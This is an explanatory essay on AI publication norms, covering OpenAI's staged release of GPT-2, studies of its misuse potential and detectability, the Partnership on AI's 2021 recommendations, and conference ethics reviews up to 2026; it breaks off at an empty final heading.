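# Publication norms in AI research: the staged release of GPT-2, the Partnership on AI's recommendations and the bird flu precedent

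## What is a publication norm, and how was GPT-2 released in stages?

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a research field about what to publish, when, in what detail and to whom. Such norms are a form of self-regulation, which researchers, laboratories, journals and conferences apply without legal compulsion. In artificial intelligence, they became publicly debated on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced a text-writing system called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI released three smaller versions before publishing the full one nine months after the announcement. The Partnership on AI, a body of companies, universities and civil society groups, published recommendations for the whole field in 2021. Biologists had already had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012, over papers on a transmissible form of H5N1 bird flu.

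Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, have a strong habit of sharing their work openly. As evidence, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites researchers' backlash against a new paywalled journal and the growing number of conferences that ask for code and data along with papers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 unusual because the field was "usually extremely open" about sharing trained models.

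In practice, few laboratories always publish a system that others can run, often for practical or commercial reasons, as Whittlestone and Ovadya point out. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 84% held that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% held the same of the trained model. 59% also favoured pre-publication review, meaning a discussion or formal check of a work's possible harms. Only 17% of the people contacted replied, and seven months of argument over GPT-2 may already have shifted opinion. Still, the figures suggest that OpenAI departed from a custom more than it broke a rule when it published its method but withheld its model.

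The case for withholding research rests on the idea of dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. Biology and computer security have dealt with this problem for decades. Security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. A year before GPT-2, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether AI researchers should likewise withhold or delay some findings, and whether certain kinds of work needed a risk assessment to decide how openly to publish them. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei are credited on both that paper and the GPT-2 announcement.

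### What a laboratory can publish or hold back

A laboratory with a new model can publish any of several things: a paper describing the method and results, the code, the training data, or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. The laboratory can instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer access through an interface, where users send in text and get text back. It can then refuse or cut off a user, which it can't do to people who have already downloaded the weights.

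Each of these helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that an unskilled attacker gets little from a paper without code or usable tools, though a paper often prompts other researchers to build them. An expert group may need no help. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's later report on GPT-2, arranges release options on a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The last two are easy to confuse because people call both "open source". In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a fully open model comes with its training data, source code and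 documentation, whereas a downloadable one usually comes with its weights and architecture while other parts stay private. Even a fully open model can be run only by people who have the computers for it. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, examines this gap between release and practical access component by component.

### GPT-2 and the decision of February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a given text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen because users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to them and other users had approved of the links. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The number of parameters is roughly a count of a model's weights and is the usual measure of its size.

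Researchers were most interested in the tasks GPT-2 had begun to learn without being trained on them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that these included answering questions about a document. The public paid attention to GPT-2's writing, which could stay coherent for a page or more, according to *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019. The announcement also reported that GPT-2 produced a reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

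GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. In October 2026 the French company Mistral introduced a model with one trillion parameters, more than 600 times as many as GPT-2 (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Training has also become much cheaper. In a note reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and said he could now train a model of the same grade in about three hours for $73.

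In February 2019 OpenAI published the technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It named four misuses that worried it:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated abusive or faked posts on social media
- automated spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

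One of OpenAI's own experiments showed how GPT-2 could be misused. After further training on Amazon reviews, the model could write new reviews with a chosen star rating.

OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work and publish it. It expected only that withholding the weights would initially limit the number of organisations able to do so and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It added that it was not sure the decision was right. Because the stated aim was a delay, a replication by someone else would not by itself prove that the policy had failed.

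The post described all this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe trace the phrase to computer security and warn against applying that field's conclusions to AI. A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet, after which the flaw is harmless, but nobody could send out a fix for people's tendency to believe plausible text.

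### Four releases in nine months

The sizes and dates below come from the timeline in OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter | Sample texts from all four sizes; part of the training data; a simple detector |
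| August | 774 million | half | First version of the report; template for a sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | all | Updated report; a stronger detector |

Older accounts list the same two smallest models with 117 million and 345 million parameters. OpenAI later explained that these original counts were wrong.

OpenAI's February post did not mention stages or give a schedule for releasing larger models. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. The term "staged release" first appears in an update that OpenAI added to the post in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) dates the change of policy to that month. The final report instead presents the releases in the table as a plan, in which OpenAI "chose a staged release process" and began with the smallest model.

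Staged release, as the May update used the term, means publishing a family of models over time, from smallest to largest, with pauses for people to study each model's properties and its effects on society. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to forgers. It hoped to learn from the public release of a weaker model before releasing a stronger one.

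People now also use the phrase for opening up a single system gradually. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends publishing the research papers first, then an interface and finally the weights. Mistral did something close to this with its trillion-parameter model. It offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and, according to Franzen, planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, that Mistral had published them. Mistral widened access to one model in stages, whereas each stage of GPT-2's release made the weights of a different model available to download.

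### How OpenAI decided on each step

For the May release OpenAI listed the considerations it had weighed:

- how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size of model
- how much human work the process still needed
- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, together with experts' guesses about uses nobody could see
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the review generator
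- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
- the opinions of outside experts and of people the model might affect

OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the 124-million one but much less risky than the full version, and noted that many groups could already train something as good. The list had no weightings and no threshold at which a model would be safe to publish. Writing for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been hard, and said the field urgently needed principled frameworks for doing so.

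OpenAI drew on two sources of evidence for these judgements. One was outside researchers who could study the larger models before their public release. By August OpenAI had four such partners. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was exploring how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was measuring how well statistical methods could detect output from versions of GPT-2 retrained on specialised text.

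Partners received either the model itself, under a legal agreement, or a secure interface to it. The agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, allowed internal research for approved purposes but prohibited commercial use and passing the model to third parties. Each partner had to report on its work every four weeks, send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The summary includes no provision for an outside arbiter if the two sides disagreed about what counted as safety. OpenAI therefore had a limited veto over independent findings about its own model, which was awkward even if it never used the veto.

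The arrangement was also hard to scale. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and every additional partner raised the chance of a leak or a hack. OpenAI suggested that a future system might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do.

OpenAI also gathered evidence by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It sorted potential attackers into three tiers: people with few skills and resources, people able to program a malicious tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no sign that they had the means to carry it out, and it attributed much of the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement.

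This method could find amateurs on forums but could miss state-backed groups, which seldom discuss their plans there. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering such groups. They also expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate ability. The absence of visible misuse was therefore reasonable evidence about these attackers but weak evidence about the most capable ones.

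### Why OpenAI published the full model

In August OpenAI said that it planned to release the 1.5-billion-parameter model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Neither changed the plan. By then several groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. In the autumn other developers released models larger than GPT-2.

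These developments weakened the case for waiting, and OpenAI could have skipped the remaining stage and published immediately. In November, OpenAI explained that it had kept to its sequence to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process" that developers of more powerful models could learn from.

OpenAI also had narrower reasons for releasing the full model. Readers in Cornell's study found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already in circulation, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Publishing the weights would also help people build detectors. Withholding them offered little protection, because OpenAI had already described the method and released smaller versions, so a determined group could build the full model itself.

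OpenAI took such trouble over a model whose dangers it considered uncertain because it wanted a test case. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August that a field hoping to build far more capable systems would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. He argued that AI had almost none, so OpenAI was creating its own.

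## Did holding GPT-2 back reduce the risk of misuse?

OpenAI's staged release delayed public downloads of a model as strong as the full GPT-2, but no evidence shows that the delay prevented harm. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It puts the delay at about four to seven months and calls the release "a partial success". The value of those months depends on how much damage the model could have done and who would have used it. OpenAI and its partners gathered a fair amount of evidence about the model's abilities but rather little about its potential users.

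### Could GPT-2 fool readers?

Solaiman and colleagues describe two experiments by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell. In the first, three sizes of GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. Each model wrote 20 continuations, and a person kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' articles credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. In August, OpenAI had reported a wider gap, with 72% of one group of readers finding the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for the real ones.

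Selecting stories by hand imitates a propagandist who has staff to read drafts. A spammer would not bother, so Kreps and McCain left out this step in the second experiment. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text from 300 stories per model. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through an online marketplace for small tasks, and each person read one story. Participants rated the story's believability, accuracy and clarity, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

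Kreps and McCain concluded that the full model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse than the next-largest model. They found no significant difference but expected one to appear with more respondents, so their data support a weaker claim. All the stories were generated from the first sentence of one article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the credibility scores may not hold for other subjects. Credibility rose more one step earlier, with the model OpenAI released in August, so on this evidence that release deserved more worry than the November one.

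In their comments, many readers said they could not follow the story's logic and some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written it. Others noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. However, people who rate an article as credible in a survey may not change their opinions or share the article, and neither experiment measured whether they did.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested a more specialised danger by retraining GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and generating about 50 texts from each resulting model. The models quickly learned the vocabulary and themes of their sources, though the white supremacist model's output digressed into an attack on Christianity for several lines. The experiment showed that someone with the weights and moderate skill could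 build a propaganda generator, but it did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

### Could software catch what readers missed?

OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate at telling the full GPT-2 model's text from human writing, in a test on long passages split evenly between the two. Accuracy passed 90% only once a text reached roughly 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. It also depended on how the model chose its words. Some detectors trained on text produced with one word-selection method did no better than chance on text produced with another, although training on the text that was hardest to detect largely fixed this.

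Even 95% accuracy is too low for a large website. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and a detector misclassifies 5% of the machine's posts and 5% of the human ones. It catches 95 of the machine's posts but also flags 495 human ones, so about five in six alarms are false. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be about ten false alarms. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

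The Middlebury team tried a detector that missed most text from their retrained models but almost never flagged human writing. They found it could still help investigators, who could grow suspicious of a network of accounts if the detector flagged even one or two percent of its posts.

### What the absence of misuse can show

OpenAI monitored forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were building anything, though this monitoring could miss the most capable groups. Solaiman and colleagues mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they don't name the governments or give their purposes.

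The lack of observed misuse doesn't show what an immediate release would have done. It is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with GPT-2 having been too weak to be worth misusing. The best clue comes from the period after 22 August, when two students put a comparable model online. By early November, OpenAI had still seen no significant action towards misuse. This suggests that an earlier release might also have done little visible harm, although the period was under three months and the public had already had half a year of warnings.

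### The quarrel of 2019

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at Nvidia, called the decision to hold GPT-2 back "Malicious BS" in a tweet quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, was milder in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a blog post of February 2019 that Zeus News reproduces. He accepted that realistic fake text carried some risk, having trained a network to fabricate product reviews in 2015. But he regarded GPT-2 as a "science-as-usual step forward" that he would expect from any of tens of laboratories within a month or two. He wrote that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for starting a serious discussion of misuse.

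OpenAI's handling of the press made the suspicion worse. It gave a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained about this. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* mocked the resulting headlines but called the embargoed briefing ordinary practice.

Shevlane explains why almost any laboratory in OpenAI's position would face this suspicion. A laboratory that warns of a dangerous new ability is also claiming credit for it, and academics guard credit closely. OpenAI's motives, whatever they were, do not determine whether its warning was sound. Lipton's forecast was at least partly wrong, because six months passed before anyone put a comparable model online, though some laboratories had built one privately by then.

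A more practical complaint was that withholding the model hurt science. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that researchers progress quickly because they can check and extend each other's models without rebuilding them. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anandkumar said that secrecy hurts the students and academics with the fewest resources and does little to stop malicious actors from replicating the model.

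OpenAI's defenders could answer the criticism about checking its results more easily than the one about resources. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a researcher in the field, noted that OpenAI had stated how many attempts each showcased text took, and judged that the paper and code met the usual standard. But a university group without tens of thousands of dollars for computing had to wait for the full release or become one of OpenAI's four partners. OpenAI conceded in its final report that private sharing should not excessively harm such researchers.

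Hugh Zhang also argued on safety grounds that GPT-2's powers should be as widely known as possible, though he allowed that a short delay with a fixed end date might be wise. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture. His argument supports publicity more clearly than it supports publishing the weights, since the February announcement had already made GPT-2 famous. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

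### The replications

Withholding GPT-2 was futile if others could easily rebuild it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, set out to show that rebuilding it was easy. OpenAI noted in its August update that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size, and two days later Gokaslan and Cohen published one. On standard tests of how well a model predicts text, theirs was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

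Their project used $500,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Google had a commercial reason to help, because it wanted researchers to train large models on its chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had wasted most of the computing, because they trained ten models and the first turned out best. He thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. That estimate supports the futility argument, but Gokaslan made it after he had already learned what to avoid.

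Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced his own replica in June and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of computing on it, again from Google. OpenAI staff called him to explain the risks of disinformation but did not fully convince him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of highly advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself might do little harm, but that researchers were setting an early precedent for whether to respect a colleague's request for caution. Leahy changed his mind at once. His replica proved much weaker than the original, but he wrote in his *Addendum* that releasing it would still undermine his message.

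Several companies also waited. Hugging Face, which develops language software, held back its larger model until OpenAI released one, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same even though it thought the danger was overstated. Nvidia published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but withheld the weights, a decision an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies can coordinate in this way because their managers can block a release, whereas university departments have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. The papers accepted at one leading conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, so a delay that depends on all of them could easily fail.

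### Do defenders need the model too?

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that they could learn to detect it. Readers trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by people. The largest Grover model could recognise text written by Grover models with 92% accuracy. Zellers told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." In May 2019 his team published the training code and smaller models but sent the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked these researchers with little more than a web search. The team published the largest generator in full in September.

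That same month Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the style of text. Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He now accepted that they were, and said researchers needed access to them to build defences.

OpenAI's experiments weaken this argument but don't refute it. OpenAI adapted its best detector from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it outperformed detectors made from GPT-2 models of the same size. A defender without the weights could therefore train a good detector on samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May. The weights are still useful because attackers can retrain a model so that its text escapes detection, and defenders who have the weights can prepare by producing such text themselves.

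### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging such cases by comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

For attackers, "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" begins with counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker would have obtained the knowledge even without the publication. An attacker who would have discovered it independently, or learned it from other attackers, gains little. The next factor is the ability to apply the knowledge, which depends on whether attackers would notice and understand the work, and on how much money, equipment and further skill they would need to use it.

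The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about a threat or be unable to act on a warning. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a defence after publication, whether an effective defence exists, and what it would cost to put in place.

Software flaws do well on this test, because attackers can often find them without help and vendors can patch them quickly. Physical systems are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

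Social habits can be even harder to change, because people need them. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody would want to give up. Readers can learn to distrust what they read, as Hugh Zhang hoped, but they may then distrust true reports as well.

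Shevlane and Dafoe do not work through OpenAI's three tiers of attacker, but their method fits them readily:

| Attacker | Could build GPT-2 unaided? | Could use published weights? | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few skills and resources | No | Only through someone else's tool | Small at first |
| Able to program a malicious tool | Usually not | Yes | Largest |
| Well funded, such as a state-sponsored group | Probably | Yes | Small |

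The middle tier gains most because its members can write a spam program around a finished model but usually lack the money or expertise to train one. Withholding weights relies on that shortage, but the two student replications show that training a model was easier than it looked, at least for people with a sponsor. Within months of the first release, programmers had also built simple interfaces to GPT-2 for Reddit and the chat service Discord, and tools like these could let unskilled people misuse a model.

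The large online platforms that defend against misuse employ many AI researchers and could probably have gained the same knowledge on their own, so publication would have helped them less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it helps prevent it. They leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm. For GPT-2, their method gives a reason to hesitate before releasing the weights but cannot determine how long to wait.

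They also reject the defence that someone else will publish the work anyway, since every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the others. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Leahy reasoned in much the same way. This reasoning is a sound guide to setting norms, but it doesn't predict what others will do. A laboratory that holds back alone while its competitors publish loses the benefits of publishing and prevents little misuse.

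### From staging weights to staging access

In 2019, Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described OpenAI's decision as the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret on safety grounds. Others soon made similar choices. By early 2020, Google had withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot while it evaluated the risks, and Microsoft had withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model. Facebook declined to publish a poker-playing system that could have helped people cheat online. Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind these decisions, and his explanation of Microsoft's decision comes from an OpenAI employee, so OpenAI's influence on them is plausible but hard to measure.

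OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, which it offered to researchers and developers through an online platform. GPT-3 cost at least ten times as much to train, so students with borrowed computing power could not easily copy it. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that such costs give a laboratory more influence over how people use its model, because few others can build a similar one.

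Staging could also reveal uses that nobody had foreseen. OpenAI later staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The company had worried about surveillance, but people began using CLIP to steer image generators, and the policy team later took this into account.

Controlled access lets a company respond to such discoveries, but only for its own model. Nobody can recall the weights that Mistral published in October 2026, even if other companies keep their models behind an interface.

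## What did the Partnership on AI recommend in 2021, and was it adopted?

While OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, it began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms for the whole field. The two organisations co-hosted a discussion in March 2019 and started working together on a project in June. In November, Solaiman and colleagues closed OpenAI's report on GPT-2 with three recommendations to other developers:

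- build frameworks for weighing the harms of a publication against its benefits
- build the legal and technical means for outside researchers to study a model's risks before its release
- open channels of communication between laboratories

OpenAI had itself lacked such channels when it released GPT-2. Before announcing the model, it did not know whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar, and afterwards it could rarely find out how far others had got in replicating it.

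The Partnership spent two years collecting opinions. In May 2020 it held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and later that year it ran a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Some researchers told it that the effects of their work on society were not their concern. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The Partnership also cites a 2020 study by Abuhamad and Rheault for this second finding. On 6 May 2021 it published its conclusions in a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Staff of member organisations contributed to the text, but the Partnership warned readers not to take it as any particular member's view.

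### Six recommendations for three audiences

The white paper deals with the later effects of research on society, including misuse, accidents and unintended uses, which the Partnership calls downstream consequences. The Partnership also counts preprints, blog posts and released code as publications, since much AI research is never published in a journal.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report each paper's contribution, likely consequences and use of computing power; make discussion of consequences normal |
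| Research leaders | Review consequences early; commend researchers who identify harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors engage with consequences; decide in a separate process whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands |

The Partnership recommended that researchers discuss consequences in proportion to how much their paper adds. Someone who makes face recognition slightly more accurate can cite an existing discussion of surveillance and add a sentence or two, while a breakthrough needs an original discussion of its consequences. The Partnership hoped this rule would spare readers the same general warnings in every paper. It also wanted figures on computing power, partly because they indicate how much an attacker would need to spend to copy the work.

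Research leaders, such as professors and laboratory managers, can step in while a project is still an idea and easy to change. The Partnership left the form of review open, from a formal approval process to regular conversations, and suggested bringing in social scientists and people the technology might harm. It asked leaders to praise researchers who find risks, because researchers may keep quiet for fear of losing funding or of a rival publishing first while a review delays their paper.

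At a conference or journal, ordinary peer reviewers would judge whether authors had thought properly about consequences, much as they already judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A panel from several disciplines, rather than the reviewers, would decide whether the work was too dangerous. The panel would look for a way to publish the paper in some form, for example by removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

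The Partnership kept these two judgements apart partly because they need different expertise, and partly because authors would learn to be less frank about risks if frankness could get a paper rejected. For the same reason, the panel should not rely on the authors' own list of risks. This only partly protects candid authors, since a worrying paragraph may prompt a reviewer to refer the paper to the panel.

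### How a face-swapping paper would fare

The Partnership mentions that face swapping has a legitimate use in film effects and an obvious harmful use in fake videos of people who have not consented. Suppose a team discovers how to swap faces using a single photograph when earlier methods needed hundreds.

The authors would explain why film studios might want the method and concentrate on how the danger now extends to anyone with one picture online. They would also report how much computing power they used, because a hobbyist could misuse the method if an ordinary home computer is enough. Ideally, their supervisor would have raised all this at the start, when the team could still plan to build a detector alongside the generator.

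Peer reviewers would give the authors credit for a thorough account, even if it was alarming. The panel would then choose between publishing everything, restricting the code and cutting part of the method. The Partnership gave no threshold for this choice. It proposed that the field develop risk levels like those for biological laboratories, and listed research that "enables the impersonation of humans" among the kinds that might need more scrutiny. It also suggested exploring an advisory board like the NSABB, which advises the US government on dual-use biology.

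### Dangers the Partnership saw in its own advice

The Partnership devoted six pages to what could go wrong with its recommendations. Researchers might treat the new duties as box-ticking and come to resent them. A completed review might create a false sense of security, because even careful people will miss some consequences. A published list of possible misuses could guide attackers, so a conference might require the list but remove parts before publication. Companies could write at length about minor risks to distract from those in their main business, and authors could understate their contribution to avoid having to discuss it. Review might also discourage basic research and reduce openness, which the Partnership still considered the responsible course for most work.

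The Partnership also admitted that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect its trade secrets. Its project page describes the case of a firm that protects intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". The Partnership suggested that authors disclose their funding and any edits their employer had made to a paper, but it offered no way to enforce disclosure of the edits.

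The Partnership could not enforce its recommendations. It could only try to persuade conferences, which can reject papers, and managers, who can stop their publication. The six recommendations also do little to encourage the communication between laboratories that OpenAI had asked for.

### What researchers and conferences accepted

Researchers were open to some of these ideas before the white paper appeared. Most respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues favoured pre-publication review, though only 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. The question covered only a norm or policy of serious discussion, so agreeing did not commit anyone to withholding a paper. Respondents generally wanted sharing code and training data to be encouraged but not required, and academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly on this.

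In 2020, before the Partnership made its recommendations, NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad effects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

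Ashurst, Hine and colleagues compiled all 1,898 statements from that year in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed 300 of them in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered subjects such as privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and certain they were. Many researchers had been unsure how reviewers would assess the statements and would have liked examples. According to the Partnership, some thought "broader impacts" meant only benefits, as in US grant applications, while others thought it meant only harms. Because researchers interpreted the question differently, the statements are weak evidence of how well they can foresee harm.

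In 2021 NeurIPS made the impact statement optional and focused it on harms, as Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) note in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. NeurIPS also added a checklist on ethics, social impact and reproducibility, and expanded its ethics review.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS accepted eight on conditions, which the authors met, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

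Whether anyone noticed a paper's ethical problems depended heavily on who read it. NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases over whether it had an ethical problem. A late keyword search by the organisers also found papers on generating faces and voices that no reviewer had flagged, and the imaginary face-swapping paper could easily have been missed in the same way.

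Other conferences and later years show a similar pattern of many flags and few rejections. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers that year. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, reported 391 flagged papers in its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), of which its ethics committee recommended rejecting four.

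When organisers described their conditions for accepting a paper, they mostly mentioned data, consent or the discussion of impact. NeurIPS ethics reviewers came closest to the Partnership's idea of partial publication in 2021, when they advised some authors to restrict the distribution of their data or code.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. It tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms, as the Partnership had urged. It asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse with safeguards, and to follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If authors break the rules, it may revoke a paper's publication or inform their employers.

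NeurIPS only partly adopted the separation that the Partnership recommended. According to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers are separate people, but they only advise and the main committee decides. An author who is candid about risks must therefore still satisfy the same committee on both the research and its ethics. NeurIPS also asks for enough information to reproduce each result, which can conflict with restricting a risky model. The Partnership had foreseen this conflict, and its project page describes a hypothetical conference that rejects a team for withholding data the team considered unsafe to publish.

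Other conferences ask for less. The 2026 review form for ICML, another large machine learning conference, included an optional ethics flag with harmful applications as one category (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). ICML had earlier offered authors a ready-made sentence saying that their work had many potential consequences but none worth highlighting. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on a statistics weblog, called this "slightly amusing". The ACL's conferences began publishing authors' checklists with their papers in 2025, and ACL Rolling Review warned in its announcement that year that misleading answers could lead to rejection without review.

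### Did the rules change the research?

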